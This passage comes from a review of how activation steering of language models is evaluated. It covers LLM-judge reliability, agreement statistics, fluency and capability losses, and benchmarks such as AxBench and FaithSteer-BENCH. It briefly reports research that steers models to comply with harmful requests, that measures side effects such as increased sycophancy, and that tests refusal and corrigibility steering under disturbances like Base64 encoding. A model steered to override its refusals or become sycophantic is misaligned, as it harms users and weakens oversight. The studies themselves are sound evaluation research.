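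This is only a suspicion, because Wu and colleagues don't compare their scores with those of a different judge. It also wouldn't clearly favour steering over the other methods, because the finetuned models learned from the same examples and an LLM also wrote the instructions for the prompting baseline. The methods most likely to be at a disadvantage are those that use sparse autoencoders, networks that find directions in a model's activations without labelled examples.

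Yang and colleagues avoid much of the problem. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write both answers in each training pair, one with the concept and one without, so little of the difference between the answers comes from which model wrote them. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, then scores the concept in the steered text. Their results can't show how much the overlap between writer and judge mattered in AxBench, because they also changed other parts of the evaluation.

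#### Wording and chance

The trials by Wu and colleagues and the weak absolute ratings found by Pan and colleagues show that a judge's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Neither shows that a particular wording favours steering. To test that, researchers would need to score the same steered and unsteered outputs with several reasonable prompts and check whether the gap between their scores changes.

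Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini as the judge at a temperature of 1, so it sampled its words randomly and could rate the same text differently on a second run. This variation largely averages out over thousands of outputs but matters more in small samples, including those used to choose a coefficient.

### Checks against people and other judges

The studies that check LLM judges against people on steered text differ so much in design that their results can't be ranked. The table includes two of the early checks described above and newer ones.

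| Check | Compared with the judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini | Labels fixed when the texts were written | Unsteered text, about 72 passages per concept | AUROC of 0.93 for the concept score |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-Chat | Other LLM judges | Hundreds of comparisons per method | Kappa of 0.393 on single comparisons; similar totals for each method |
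| Li and colleagues' judges, two versions of GPT-3 | People who didn't know which model wrote the answer | Steered and unsteered answers from one model | No visible bias towards either; no agreement rate |
| Panickssery and colleagues' judge, GPT-4 | The authors | A sample of unstated size | Good match, in the authors' opinion |

The two newer checks provide little evidence of how well judges agree with people on broken text. The one in AxBench used unsteered text, and Pan and colleagues steered fairly gently, at about 15 per cent of the activation norm, so their judges probably saw mostly fluent answers. This is a serious gap because AxBench's overall score depends heavily on whether a judge gives a 0 or a 1.

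Their description also doesn't make clear whether the sample included broken text. This is a serious gap because AxBench's overall score depends heavily on the difference between 0 and 1. Pan and colleagues' comparison of judges doesn't fill the gap, because they kept the steering fairly gentle, at about 15 per cent of the activation norm, and their judges probably saw mostly fluent answers.

#### What the statistics miss

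A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't change if the judge gives every output an extra point. It can also stay high when the judge is more generous to steered text, which is the error that matters most here. A more direct measure is

bias = (J − H for steered text) − (J − H for unsteered text)

where J is the judge's average score and H is the average human score. Suppose people give steered answers 1.0 and unsteered answers 0.4, while the judge gives them 1.5 and 0.5. The bias is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the judge reports a steering effect of 1.0 when people see only 0.6. Of the checks in the table, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, although they describe the result only in words.

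Percentage agreement has a different weakness. If 90 per cent of a sample is fluent, a judge that calls everything fluent will agree with people 90 per cent of the time and miss every broken output. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A judge that calls everything fluent gets a kappa of 0. Pan and colleagues' kappa of 0.393 would mean that the judges agreed on about 70 per cent of comparisons if both chose the steered answer half the time and never declared a tie, since chance agreement would then be 50 per cent.

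All of these statistics also depend on which outputs the researchers sample. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) shows this in a task unrelated to steering, deciding whether two entries describe the same thing. Three LLM judges had rank correlations with people of 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among pairs that really matched. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the judges were worse on matching pairs, because people gave all of those pairs high scores, and a correlation tends to be low when the scores barely vary.

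On steered text, the correlation between an LLM judge's scores and human scores could easily depend on how much of the sample is fluent. If half of the sample is gibberish and half is fluent, a judge can get a high correlation just by telling the two apart, even if it can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one. If the sample contains only fluent answers, an adequate judge may get a low correlation. Reporting agreement separately for fluent and broken text, along with the spread of the human scores, would distinguish these cases.

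#### When the other judge is also a model

Agreement between two LLM judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes. If both score repetition of a concept as strong expression of it, they will agree but both be wrong. Jafari and colleagues report strong agreement among LLM judges on selected outputs and rightly treat their comparison with human ratings as a separate check.

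Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since at least one judge must differ from what people would say. Pan and colleagues attribute their low kappa to the task, because deciding which of two answers emphasises a value more is subjective. That is plausible, but unreliable judges would also produce a low kappa. High agreement among people on the same comparisons would suggest that the judges are unreliable, while low agreement would support Pan and colleagues' explanation.

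### Why low agreement among people sets a ceiling

When people disagree, even an ideal judge can't agree closely with each of them. Suppose that each person's rating reflects a view shared by all raters plus some individual error, and that the errors are unrelated. If two people's ratings then have a correlation of, say, 0.6, each person's correlation with the shared view is

√0.6 ≈ 0.77

A judge that captured the shared view perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.77 with any one person. If a real judge correlates at 0.6 with individual raters, its estimated correlation with the shared view is 0.6 / 0.77, or about 0.77. A single human rater has the same correlation with the shared view, so the judge would be roughly as good as one more person.

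Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling because their individual errors partly cancel. If five raters' ratings correlate at 0.6 with one another, their average correlates at about 0.94 with the shared view. The meaning of the judge's 0.6 therefore depends on how researchers calculate it. If they compare the judge with the average of all five people, the judge's estimated correlation with the shared view falls to 0.6 / 0.94, or about 0.64, which is clearly worse than a single person's. Researchers should therefore report which comparison they made.

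People sometimes agree with each other much more closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of two LLM judges that did not involve steering, nine people rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967. The ceiling on a judge's correlation with these ratings is about 0.98, so any large disagreement between a judge and the raters must come almost entirely from the judge. The raters also agreed on the actual scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.996, in a version that, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one rater is consistently harsher than the others.

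Steered text may leave more room for disagreement. AxBench's concepts, for example, include "references to rental services and associated equipment", and people can reasonably differ over whether a passing mention of a hired van deserves a score of 1 or 2. A clearer rubric might raise agreement among people, which would allow a stricter test of the judge. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a judge is better than the average rater or just as inconsistent.

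### Rankings and single outputs

A judge that often gets single outputs wrong can still put methods in the right order. Imagine one that is right about 70 per cent of prompts, with errors that don't depend on the method. If steering truly succeeds on a share q of prompts, the judge will report a success rate of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

A method that succeeds on 70 per cent of prompts will appear to succeed on 58 per cent, and one that succeeds on 60 per cent will appear to succeed on 54. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. With 800 prompts per method, a 4-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. With 5,000, it is about four times, so a large test can make up for a noisy judge.

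Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their judges often disagreed about single comparisons, but the totals hardly changed when GPT-4o judged the full set of methods again. The best method's net effect was 15.25 points with one judge and 15.42 with the other. The main comparison also showed a gain when GPT-5-mini judged it. These results support the ranking of the methods much better than they support any single verdict.

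Comparing steering methods with an imperfect LLM judge works only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the method. Suppose method A gives a coherent answer with the target concept on 60 per cent of prompts. Method B does so on 50 per cent, and on another 15 per cent it produces garbled text full of words related to the concept. A judge that counts the garbled text as success will score B at 65 per cent and A at 60. Testing more prompts will make the wrong ranking look more certain, and so will adding a second judge with the same weakness.

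Noise can also make steering look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues chose the coefficient for each concept using only five outputs per setting, then tested it on five others. If the judge mistakenly gives one broken output a fluency score of 1 instead of 0, the average for that setting can rise by as much as 0.3. This can lead researchers to pick a coefficient that is too large, which then does badly on the test outputs. Prompting doesn't have this problem because it has no coefficient to choose.

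Single verdicts matter most for claims about reliability, which depend on how often steering fails. If steering truly backfires on 10 per cent of prompts, the judge that is right 70 per cent of the time will report failures on 34 per cent:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

Most of those apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. Researchers can correct the failure count if they know the judge's error rate, but estimating that rate requires a sample of steered outputs that people have labelled. The correction doesn't identify the prompts on which steering actually failed, so anyone studying those prompts has to read the outputs or use a better judge.

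## Losses in fluency and general capability under steering

Researchers can use a judge that agrees well with people to check whether steered text reads naturally and shows the intended behaviour, but they need other tests to check whether the model still knows as much chemistry or can still work through a long calculation. Steering can damage those abilities because experimenters usually add the vector at many tokens that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Several kinds of test can detect this damage, and a model can pass one while failing another.

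| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on fixed text | Worse prediction of ordinary writing | Errors that build up when the model continues its own text |
| Perplexity of the steered text, measured with another model | Garbled or very unusual wording | Repetition, which is easy to predict |
| Judged fluency | Broken grammar, nonsense, obvious loops | Wrong answers in good prose |
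| Repetition measures | Loops and stock phrases | Varied nonsense and invented facts |
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Lost knowledge and weaker short reasoning | Failures in free writing |
| Long tasks with a checkable answer | Small errors that accumulate, failure to finish | Damage to other kinds of task |

### Perplexity on fixed text

Perplexity on a fixed passage can understate the damage a user would see from steering. The steered model predicts each word of the passage from the actual preceding words, so a bad prediction doesn't carry over to later ones. When the model generates its own text, a bad word becomes part of the text it has to continue.

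It can also overstate it, because successful steering should change some predictions. A model steered towards cheerfulness ought to find a neutral sentence from an encyclopedia slightly less likely. Suppose steering halves the probability of the actual next token at a fraction f of positions and changes nothing elsewhere. Perplexity then rises by a factor of

2^f

If steering halves the probability of the correct next token at 5 per cent of positions, perplexity rises by about 3.5 per cent. The average rise of 6.63 per cent that Raj found on Wikipedia text would correspond to halving it at about 9 per cent of positions. Li and colleagues roughly doubled perplexity in Vicuna, which would require halving it at every position. A small rise could therefore come from a vector that mostly affects relevant words, but a doubling is hard to explain that way.

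However, perplexity doesn't show which words' probabilities changed. A thousandfold fall in probability at just 1 per cent of positions would raise perplexity by about 7 per cent. If those positions held the digits in a calculation, the model could become useless at arithmetic with only this small rise in perplexity.

### Perplexity and repetition in steered text

Other researchers compute the perplexity of what the steered model writes. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested how well this measures fluency. They made models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, and measured perplexity with a separate model, since steering may distort the steered model's own probabilities. Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with an LLM judge's fluency scores.

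Their printed examples show why. The table also gives the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Repetitive text has a low ratio.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.2 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.6 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 | 0.9 |
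| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.9 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity, even though it is the worst text, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The carrot question has the highest because it is short and combines words that rarely occur together. Fine-tuned models, which often wrote in an ornate style, also had high perplexity although their text was fluent.

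The type-token ratio did much better, with a correlation of 0.81, partly because the judge's instructions give repetitive text as an example of the lowest fluency score. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio is fair only between outputs of similar length. It would also give a perfect score to a list of random words with no repeats. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it will remain sensitive enough for better steering methods, which may damage text in subtler ways than repetition.

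They also checked their judge against human ratings of outputs that included steered text, which AxBench's check did not. They rated 1,200 outputs without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency ratings matched the judge's exactly in about 85 per cent of cases and differed by the full two points in only 15 cases, for a weighted kappa of 0.620. The raters agreed better with one another, with an average kappa of 0.82 on a small shared sample. This is good evidence that an LLM judge can detect broken text. However, the agreement figures combine all the methods, so they don't show whether the judge is equally strict with each one.

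A single answer can also be too short to reveal repetition. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards compassion in ten-turn conversations. When they added the same vector to every token, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent by the ninth turn. Another of their methods kept this share stable. They also measured how probable the text was under the unsteered model, but only over the first 50 tokens of each answer. This cutoff makes answers of different lengths comparable, but would miss an answer that becomes less fluent later.

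### Coherent answers from a less capable model

The same study shows that a coherence score is a poor measure of capability. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive of upset users. They then tried three steering methods to restore honesty or compassion.

**Uniform steering** adds the same vector to every token, as in the basic equation. The other two methods first compute each token's projection, ρ, which is the activation's position along the steering direction. They compare it with a boundary, m, that separates the two kinds of training example, and leave the token alone unless ρ is below m. If it is, **target steering** moves the token to a fixed position s on the desired side:

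shift = s − ρ

**Mirror steering** reflects it across the boundary, scaled by the coefficient:

shift = 2α(m − ρ)

An LLM judge scored the text from 0 to 100 on both the trait and coherence. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that gave a high trait score while keeping coherence to at least 90 per cent of its normal level, and ran MMLU at those settings. The unsteered model scored 82.2 on MMLU.

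| Method | Trait score without steering | Trait score with steering | Coherence | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, uniform | 24 | 75 | 89 | about 13 |
| Honesty, target | 24 | 77 | 87 | about 16 |
| Honesty, mirror | 24 | 62 | 89 | about 3 |
| Compassion, uniform | 25 | 78 | 87 | about 7 |
| Compassion, target | 25 | 75 | 91 | about 4 |
| Compassion, mirror | 25 | 71 | 95 | about 0 |

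The three honesty settings have almost the same coherence, but their MMLU losses range from 3 to 16 points. Anyone who looked only at honesty and coherence would probably choose target steering, which has the largest MMLU loss. The results support the claim in the paper's title that coherence is not sacrificed, but they also show that a model can stay coherent while losing capability.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the large loss to the position of the honesty boundary. In Llama, tokens from ordinary questions often have projections near or just below this boundary, so target steering shifts them as if they were dishonest. If the boundary is at 0 and the target at 10, target steering moves an ordinary token at −0.1 by 10.1, while mirror steering with the study's coefficient of 4 moves it by only 0.8. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, target steering for honesty lowered the MMLU score by only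 about 0.6 points, which supports their explanation.

Mirror steering also restored less honesty, so part of its advantage may come from steering less.

#### Why the coefficient has to match

The study's toxicity test shows what can go wrong when researchers measure capability under weaker steering than they used for their main result. With uniform steering at α = 3, Herbster and colleagues raised the non-toxicity score of a model with an abusive system prompt from 19.6 to 85.0. The steered model's coherence score was 90.5. They also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to everyday instructions. A win rate of 50 per cent means no loss.

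The steered model's win rate was 37 per cent at α = 1, a clear but perhaps tolerable loss, and 6 per cent at α = 3. A paper that reported non-toxicity at α = 3 alongside the win rate at α = 1 would have hidden the fall to 6 per cent. Readers couldn't even roughly estimate the win rate at α = 3 from the one at α = 1, because the damage isn't proportional to α.

This comparison is also mismatched, though less so, because the toxicity scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29. Herbster and colleagues note that both layers steer effectively, but the win rate at layer 26 could still differ from 6 per cent.

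### Feature steering against prompting on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of behavioural gains and capability losses. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples that do and don't fit it. The tool then finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets and calculates how far to raise or lower each feature. This method, called feature steering, changes several learned directions at once instead of adding a single CAA vector.

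Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 requested behaviours, including humour, formality, empathy and being misleading. They compared Auto Steer with an unsteered model, a prompt that simply requested the behaviour, and Auto Steer combined with that prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning for coherence and the requested behaviour on five-point scales.

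| Model and measure | Unsteered | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B, MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting in both models, but accuracy was about 20 points lower in the smaller model and 13 to 14 points lower in the larger one. The drops reported in the paper's abstract, from 66 to 46 per cent and from 87 to 73 per cent, are measured from the prompted models. Compared with the unsteered models, accuracy fell by about 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one.

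The averages include requests for styles that exam answers already largely have. These answers are usually formal, for example, so the unsteered models scored 4.9 for professionalism. Losses were modest for requests such as being concise or diplomatic, with accuracy near 61 per cent in the smaller model. They were much larger for styles that exam answers normally lack. Steering the smaller model towards humour cut accuracy to 32.2 per cent, and steering it to be educational cut it to 24.7 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give.

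The model may still have known the answers, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. The smaller model's accuracy would fall from 64.1 to 46.3 per cent if it omitted the tag in 28 per cent of responses and remained as accurate in the rest. Forgotten answers and missing tags both matter to a user, but they need different remedies. Reporting the share of missing answers separately would distinguish them.

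The scoring rule also helps explain why more coherent responses were more often right. Responses were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time when their coherence was near 1, and 70 to 90 per cent when it was 5. For individual responses, though, the correlation was only about 0.30, so coherence accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was right. That is far too little for a coherence score to replace an accuracy test.

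Sprejer and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to steering itself rather than to the requested behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. This is weak evidence on its own, since prompting barely changed the behaviour, especially in the larger model. Their results from combining the two methods are better evidence. In the smaller model, the combination produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and lost less accuracy, so a stronger behaviour doesn't necessarily come with a larger loss.

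The paper tested only the tool's default strength, which may have been too high. It acknowledges that this could also explain why the smaller model degraded more. The behaviour and coherence scores come from a judge that wasn't checked against human ratings, but the accuracy scores don't depend on that judge.

### Long answers and invented facts

The exam questions above were harder to answer under steering than ordinary multiple-choice questions, because the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Long calculations and programs are harder still, because one mistake can make the result wrong.

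Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps and the model can't recover from an error. If it gets each step right with probability 0.999, it completes about 95 per cent of tasks. If steering lowers that probability to 0.99, it completes about 61 per cent. On a test that needed only one such step, the same change would lower the score by less than one percentage point. Real models can sometimes correct themselves, so the example overstates the loss, but it suggests why performance on mathematical word problems fell in Raj's study at settings that had passed three multiple-choice benchmarks.

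Macocco and colleagues similarly argue that MMLU tests recognition of facts, which has little to do with most goals of steering, such as changing style, and that its format can't show how the model's writing has changed. MMLU did reveal large losses in the studies above, so a low score is a useful warning, but a stable score doesn't show that longer answers are intact.

Summaries are a harder test because they must be both well written and faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers. They varied topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity, with steering coefficients from −5 to 5.

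As the coefficient grew, the summaries got worse in two stages. At first they contained invented facts that suited the steering. A model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes made up good news. At higher coefficients the text turned into repetitions of words associated with the vector. Sentiment steering produced more invented facts than steering for reading difficulty, which mostly affects style.

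The first stage is more worrying for evaluation because a summary containing an invented event can still be fluent, coherent and varied in vocabulary. The invention raises the sentiment score and has no effect on MMLU. Braun and colleagues noticed the inventions by reading summaries and don't report how often they occurred. They warn that their automatic measures can't fully capture subtle ones.

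Those measures included the overlap between each summary and a reference summary. In Llama 8B, the overlap was stable for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and then fell. For toxicity, it fell sharply at coefficients above 1. Like perplexity, overlap should worsen somewhat when steering works, because a cheerful summary will share fewer words with a neutral reference. Checking each claim against the article would distinguish this harmless change in wording from made-up claims, but it would take much more work.

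### Changes in untargeted safety behaviour

Steering can also change how a model treats users without affecting its fluency or knowledge. According to Sprejer and colleagues, an Anthropic team led by Durmus reported such effects in 2024, when it used feature steering to reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team found that steering had unpredictable effects on behaviours it hadn't targeted, and that the model lost coherence at extreme settings.

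*SteeringSafety* measures these changes more systematically. It steers three models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods, and then tests the behaviours that weren't the target. It combines the changes into a score called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

with the average taken over all the untargeted datasets. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10, although the average change is only 5.

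Entanglement was generally highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and for moral and political judgements. Some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76 per cent. Average entanglement stayed below 2 per cent on the two reasoning benchmarks. Researchers who checked only reasoning benchmarks could therefore conclude that steering had no side effects, even if it had made the model more sycophantic.

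The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Making models comply with harmful requests didn't always make them more toxic, and one method of doing so made two models less likely to misrepresent a user's opinion. Entanglement counts such improvements in the same way as harm, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less safe.

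### Are the losses inherent?

The comparisons above suggest that most of the loss depends on how researchers steer and how strongly. Some may come from the request itself, since a model can't easily write a cheerful summary of a disaster that is also faithful to the article.

#### How far the method matters

To show that one method does less damage than another, researchers need to compare them at about the same behavioural effect. Herbster and colleagues nearly do this in their toxicity test. Uniform steering scored 85.0 for non-toxicity and target steering scored 83.1, but the AlpacaEval win rate was 6 per cent for uniform steering and between 44 and 51 per cent for target steering at every coefficient they tried. Even allowing for the difference in layers, that gap is too large to be explained by target steering's slightly weaker effect on toxicity.

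Target steering had no such advantage for honesty in Llama. It matched uniform steering on the trait and lost slightly more on MMLU, so leaving some tokens unsteered helps only if the method picks the right ones.

*SteeringSafety* supports this conclusion with conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that seem to need it. For harmful requests, this kept the full effect and brought entanglement close to its level under the paper's more cautious default settings. It worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold for steering. Braun and colleagues decided whether to steer at each token, which reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control in most cases, perhaps simply because it resulted in less steering.

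#### How far the dose matters

Sentiment steering barely changed the quality of Llama 8B's summaries at moderate coefficients but damaged it at large ones. When *SteeringSafety* dropped its limit on KL divergence, entanglement often more than doubled, while steering toward harmful compliance and against hallucination became at least as effective. Large losses therefore often result from seeking the strongest possible effect.

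Combining steering with a prompt can reduce the steering coefficient needed. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Braun and colleagues shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 using a suitable prompt and a coefficient of 0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5. At the same large coefficient, the combination did more damage than steering alone, so it helps only if researchers lower the coefficient.

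Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to control and kept better output quality, but Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. The two studies used different tasks and steered different parts of the network, so they may not have steered larger models with comparable strength.

#### Assistants and the removal of concepts

Macocco and colleagues also compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. They tested CAA, Inference-Time Intervention and Linear AcT, which changes activations to resemble those from examples of the target concept. In base models, steering introduced the concept but made the text much less fluent and relevant to the prompt. CAA gave the best balance between introducing the concept and preserving text quality. In the instruction-tuned versions, the text stayed fluent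 but hardly mentioned the concept.

They conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. This is important if true, because most people use instruction-tuned models. But a coefficient that was too low would also leave fluency intact and have little effect, and their description of the setup doesn't mention a separate search for stronger settings in these models. They also applied CAA to the attention outputs of all layers, unlike the original method. Several other studies have clearly changed the behaviour of instruction-tuned models by steering them, so this result is better evidence about these settings than about steering in general.

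Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts more effectively than steering did, and with better fluency. But every steering method did better than both at removing toxic language, which suggests that the advantage of prompting in AxBench may not extend to removing a behaviour.

However, Macocco and colleagues took their fluency scores from the experiments on introducing concepts, not from those on toxicity. They instructed their toxicity judge to ignore relevance and coherence, so it would give harmless gibberish the same top score as a polite answer. Steering removed more toxicity, but the scores don't show how much of the remaining text was usable.

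## What changes when many methods face the same tests

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) introduced AUSteer, which steers a few selected components of a model's activations. Gemma-2-9B answered 84.0 per cent of commonsense and maths questions correctly with AUSteer's selection, and 79.1 per cent with randomly selected components. Yang and colleagues tested AUSteer and 22 other methods on the same model. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and AUSteer had no measurable effect. Across 50 concepts, it changed AxBench's overall score, which runs from 0 to 2, by −0.01, while a control vector built from randomly split training examples changed it by 0.03.

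AUSteer may be good at steering a model towards right answers but bad at introducing topics, or Yang and colleagues may have set it up poorly. Either way, readers of the original paper could not have known that the benefit might not appear in other tests. A shared benchmark gives every method the same models, training examples, prompts and judge, so a gap between two scores is more likely to come from the methods themselves. It also includes alternatives that the inventors of a new method have little incentive to tune, such as a well-written prompt. But if the benchmark doesn't measure a side effect, it misses that side effect for every method.

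### AxBench

AxBench covers 500 concepts, taken from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues gave each method 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. One task was to detect whether a passage contained the concept. The other was to steer the model into mentioning the concept while it answered an ordinary instruction. The judge scored these answers for concept, relevance and fluency.

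For each concept, AxBench had the model answer ten instructions at 14 coefficients, chose the coefficient on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. It fixed the layers in advance to match the available autoencoders. This prevents choosing a layer because a method happens to score well there, but it can also lower a method's score. DiffMean, a mean-difference vector much like CAA's, scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20.

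The table shows average results over both models and all layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An LLM writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | Retrains all weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
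| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting beats all existing methods, followed by finetuning. This depends partly on how they classify LoReFT. They count it as finetuning, but Yang and colleagues count it as activation steering because it changes activations, not weights. In one of the four settings, LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting (0.701 to 0.698). For simple vectors such as DiffMean, the conclusion holds however LoReFT is classified, because prompting scored almost four times as high.

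The comparison also shows that detection is a poor predictor of steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, instead of the one with the matching label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Classification accuracy in a paper is therefore weak evidence that its steering vector steers well.

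#### Methods that have since passed prompting

In Heyman and Vandeputte's own tests, A-PSR, the version of their prompt-imitation method that steers every layer, beat prompting on AxBench's score in both Gemma models. Yang and colleagues found the same when they ran it on 50 concepts. A-PSR raised the score by 0.95 in the smaller model and 1.18 in the larger one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. LoReFT also slightly beat prompting in the smaller model, with a gain of 0.88.

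A-PSR's lead depends on having enough training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it gained 0.63 and 0.91 in the two models. Prompting, which needs no training examples, gained 0.79 and 1.06.

Other new methods beat older steering vectors but not prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that its method scored 0.28 to 0.32 points higher on AxBench than the best activation method it was compared with, but still lower than prompting. However, it beat prompting in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

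AxBench's task may be unusually well suited to prompts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark because its concepts are often very narrow and because it samples its test instructions instead of designing them to test the concept. For example, a model may have to mention rental equipment while explaining evolution. The prompting baseline is built for this, since the LLM that writes the prompt is told to make the model mention the concept even where it seems out of place. An equally direct instruction for making a model more truthful is harder to write, because the model may not be able to identify which of its answers are false. AxBench is therefore good evidence that prompts are better than most steering vectors at introducing topics, but weaker evidence about steering in general.

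### FaithSteer-BENCH

AxBench lets each method use a different coefficient for every concept, but someone who deploys a steered model may have to choose one coefficient and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well steering works under that restriction. It reports full results for four chat and base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions to measure eight behaviours. The four steering methods are CAA, a version of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and two that use principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

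They choose the coefficient on calibration questions that appear in no other test. For each candidate coefficient, they calculate the average probability of the target answer for each behaviour, take a fixed quantile of those averages, and keep the coefficient with the highest quantile value. This gave a coefficient of 1 for CAA in every model. For the other methods, it gave 20 in three models and 2 in Gemma-7B. A method then has to pass three tests without further adjustment.

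| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15; accuracy up by at least 0.05; variance between questions no more than 0.02 |
| Capability | Average accuracy on four benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | At least 80 per cent of the target answer's probability remains under the worst of six disturbances |

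The disturbances include a role for the model to play, a rule that conflicts with the behaviour, answers labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and a translation into Chinese. Another encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, and another builds the vector from a tenth of the data.

Only CAA and ITI had results for all six disturbances, and only for refusal. Both methods failed the control test in all four models. CAA passed the capability test in every model, while ITI failed it in every model, with losses of 5 to 11 points. Only CAA in Gemma-7B passed the robustness test. Capability losses were even larger for methods based on principal components. Averaged over the eight behaviours, one of these methods lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's scores by 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on MMLU, while CAA barely lowered them.

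#### How much the pass marks decide

By the printed averages, none of the 128 combinations of behaviour, method and model meets all four requirements of the control test, but a method can fail the test and still change behaviour substantially. ITI raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on refusal from 0.32 to 0.74, but failed because the target answer's average probability was only 0.64 and the variance was 0.03. Some failures also depend on where the pass marks were set. If the required rise in probability were 0.10 instead of 0.15, CAA in Gemma-7B would pass for both hallucination and corrigibility. Ding and colleagues chose the pass marks by inspection on separate development data, so they didn't adjust them to the test results, but another team could reasonably have chosen different ones.

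The variance requirement is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The first definition is the variance of whether each answer is correct, which would be about 0.17 at an accuracy of 0.78, but the table lists 0.05 at that accuracy. The second is the variance in how much steering changes the probability, which fits the table better. The table also lists identical results for corrigibility and hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat for every method, which is probably a copying error.

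The robustness test has a more serious problem. It divides the probability under disturbance by the probability without it:

retention = p(disturbed) / p(clean)

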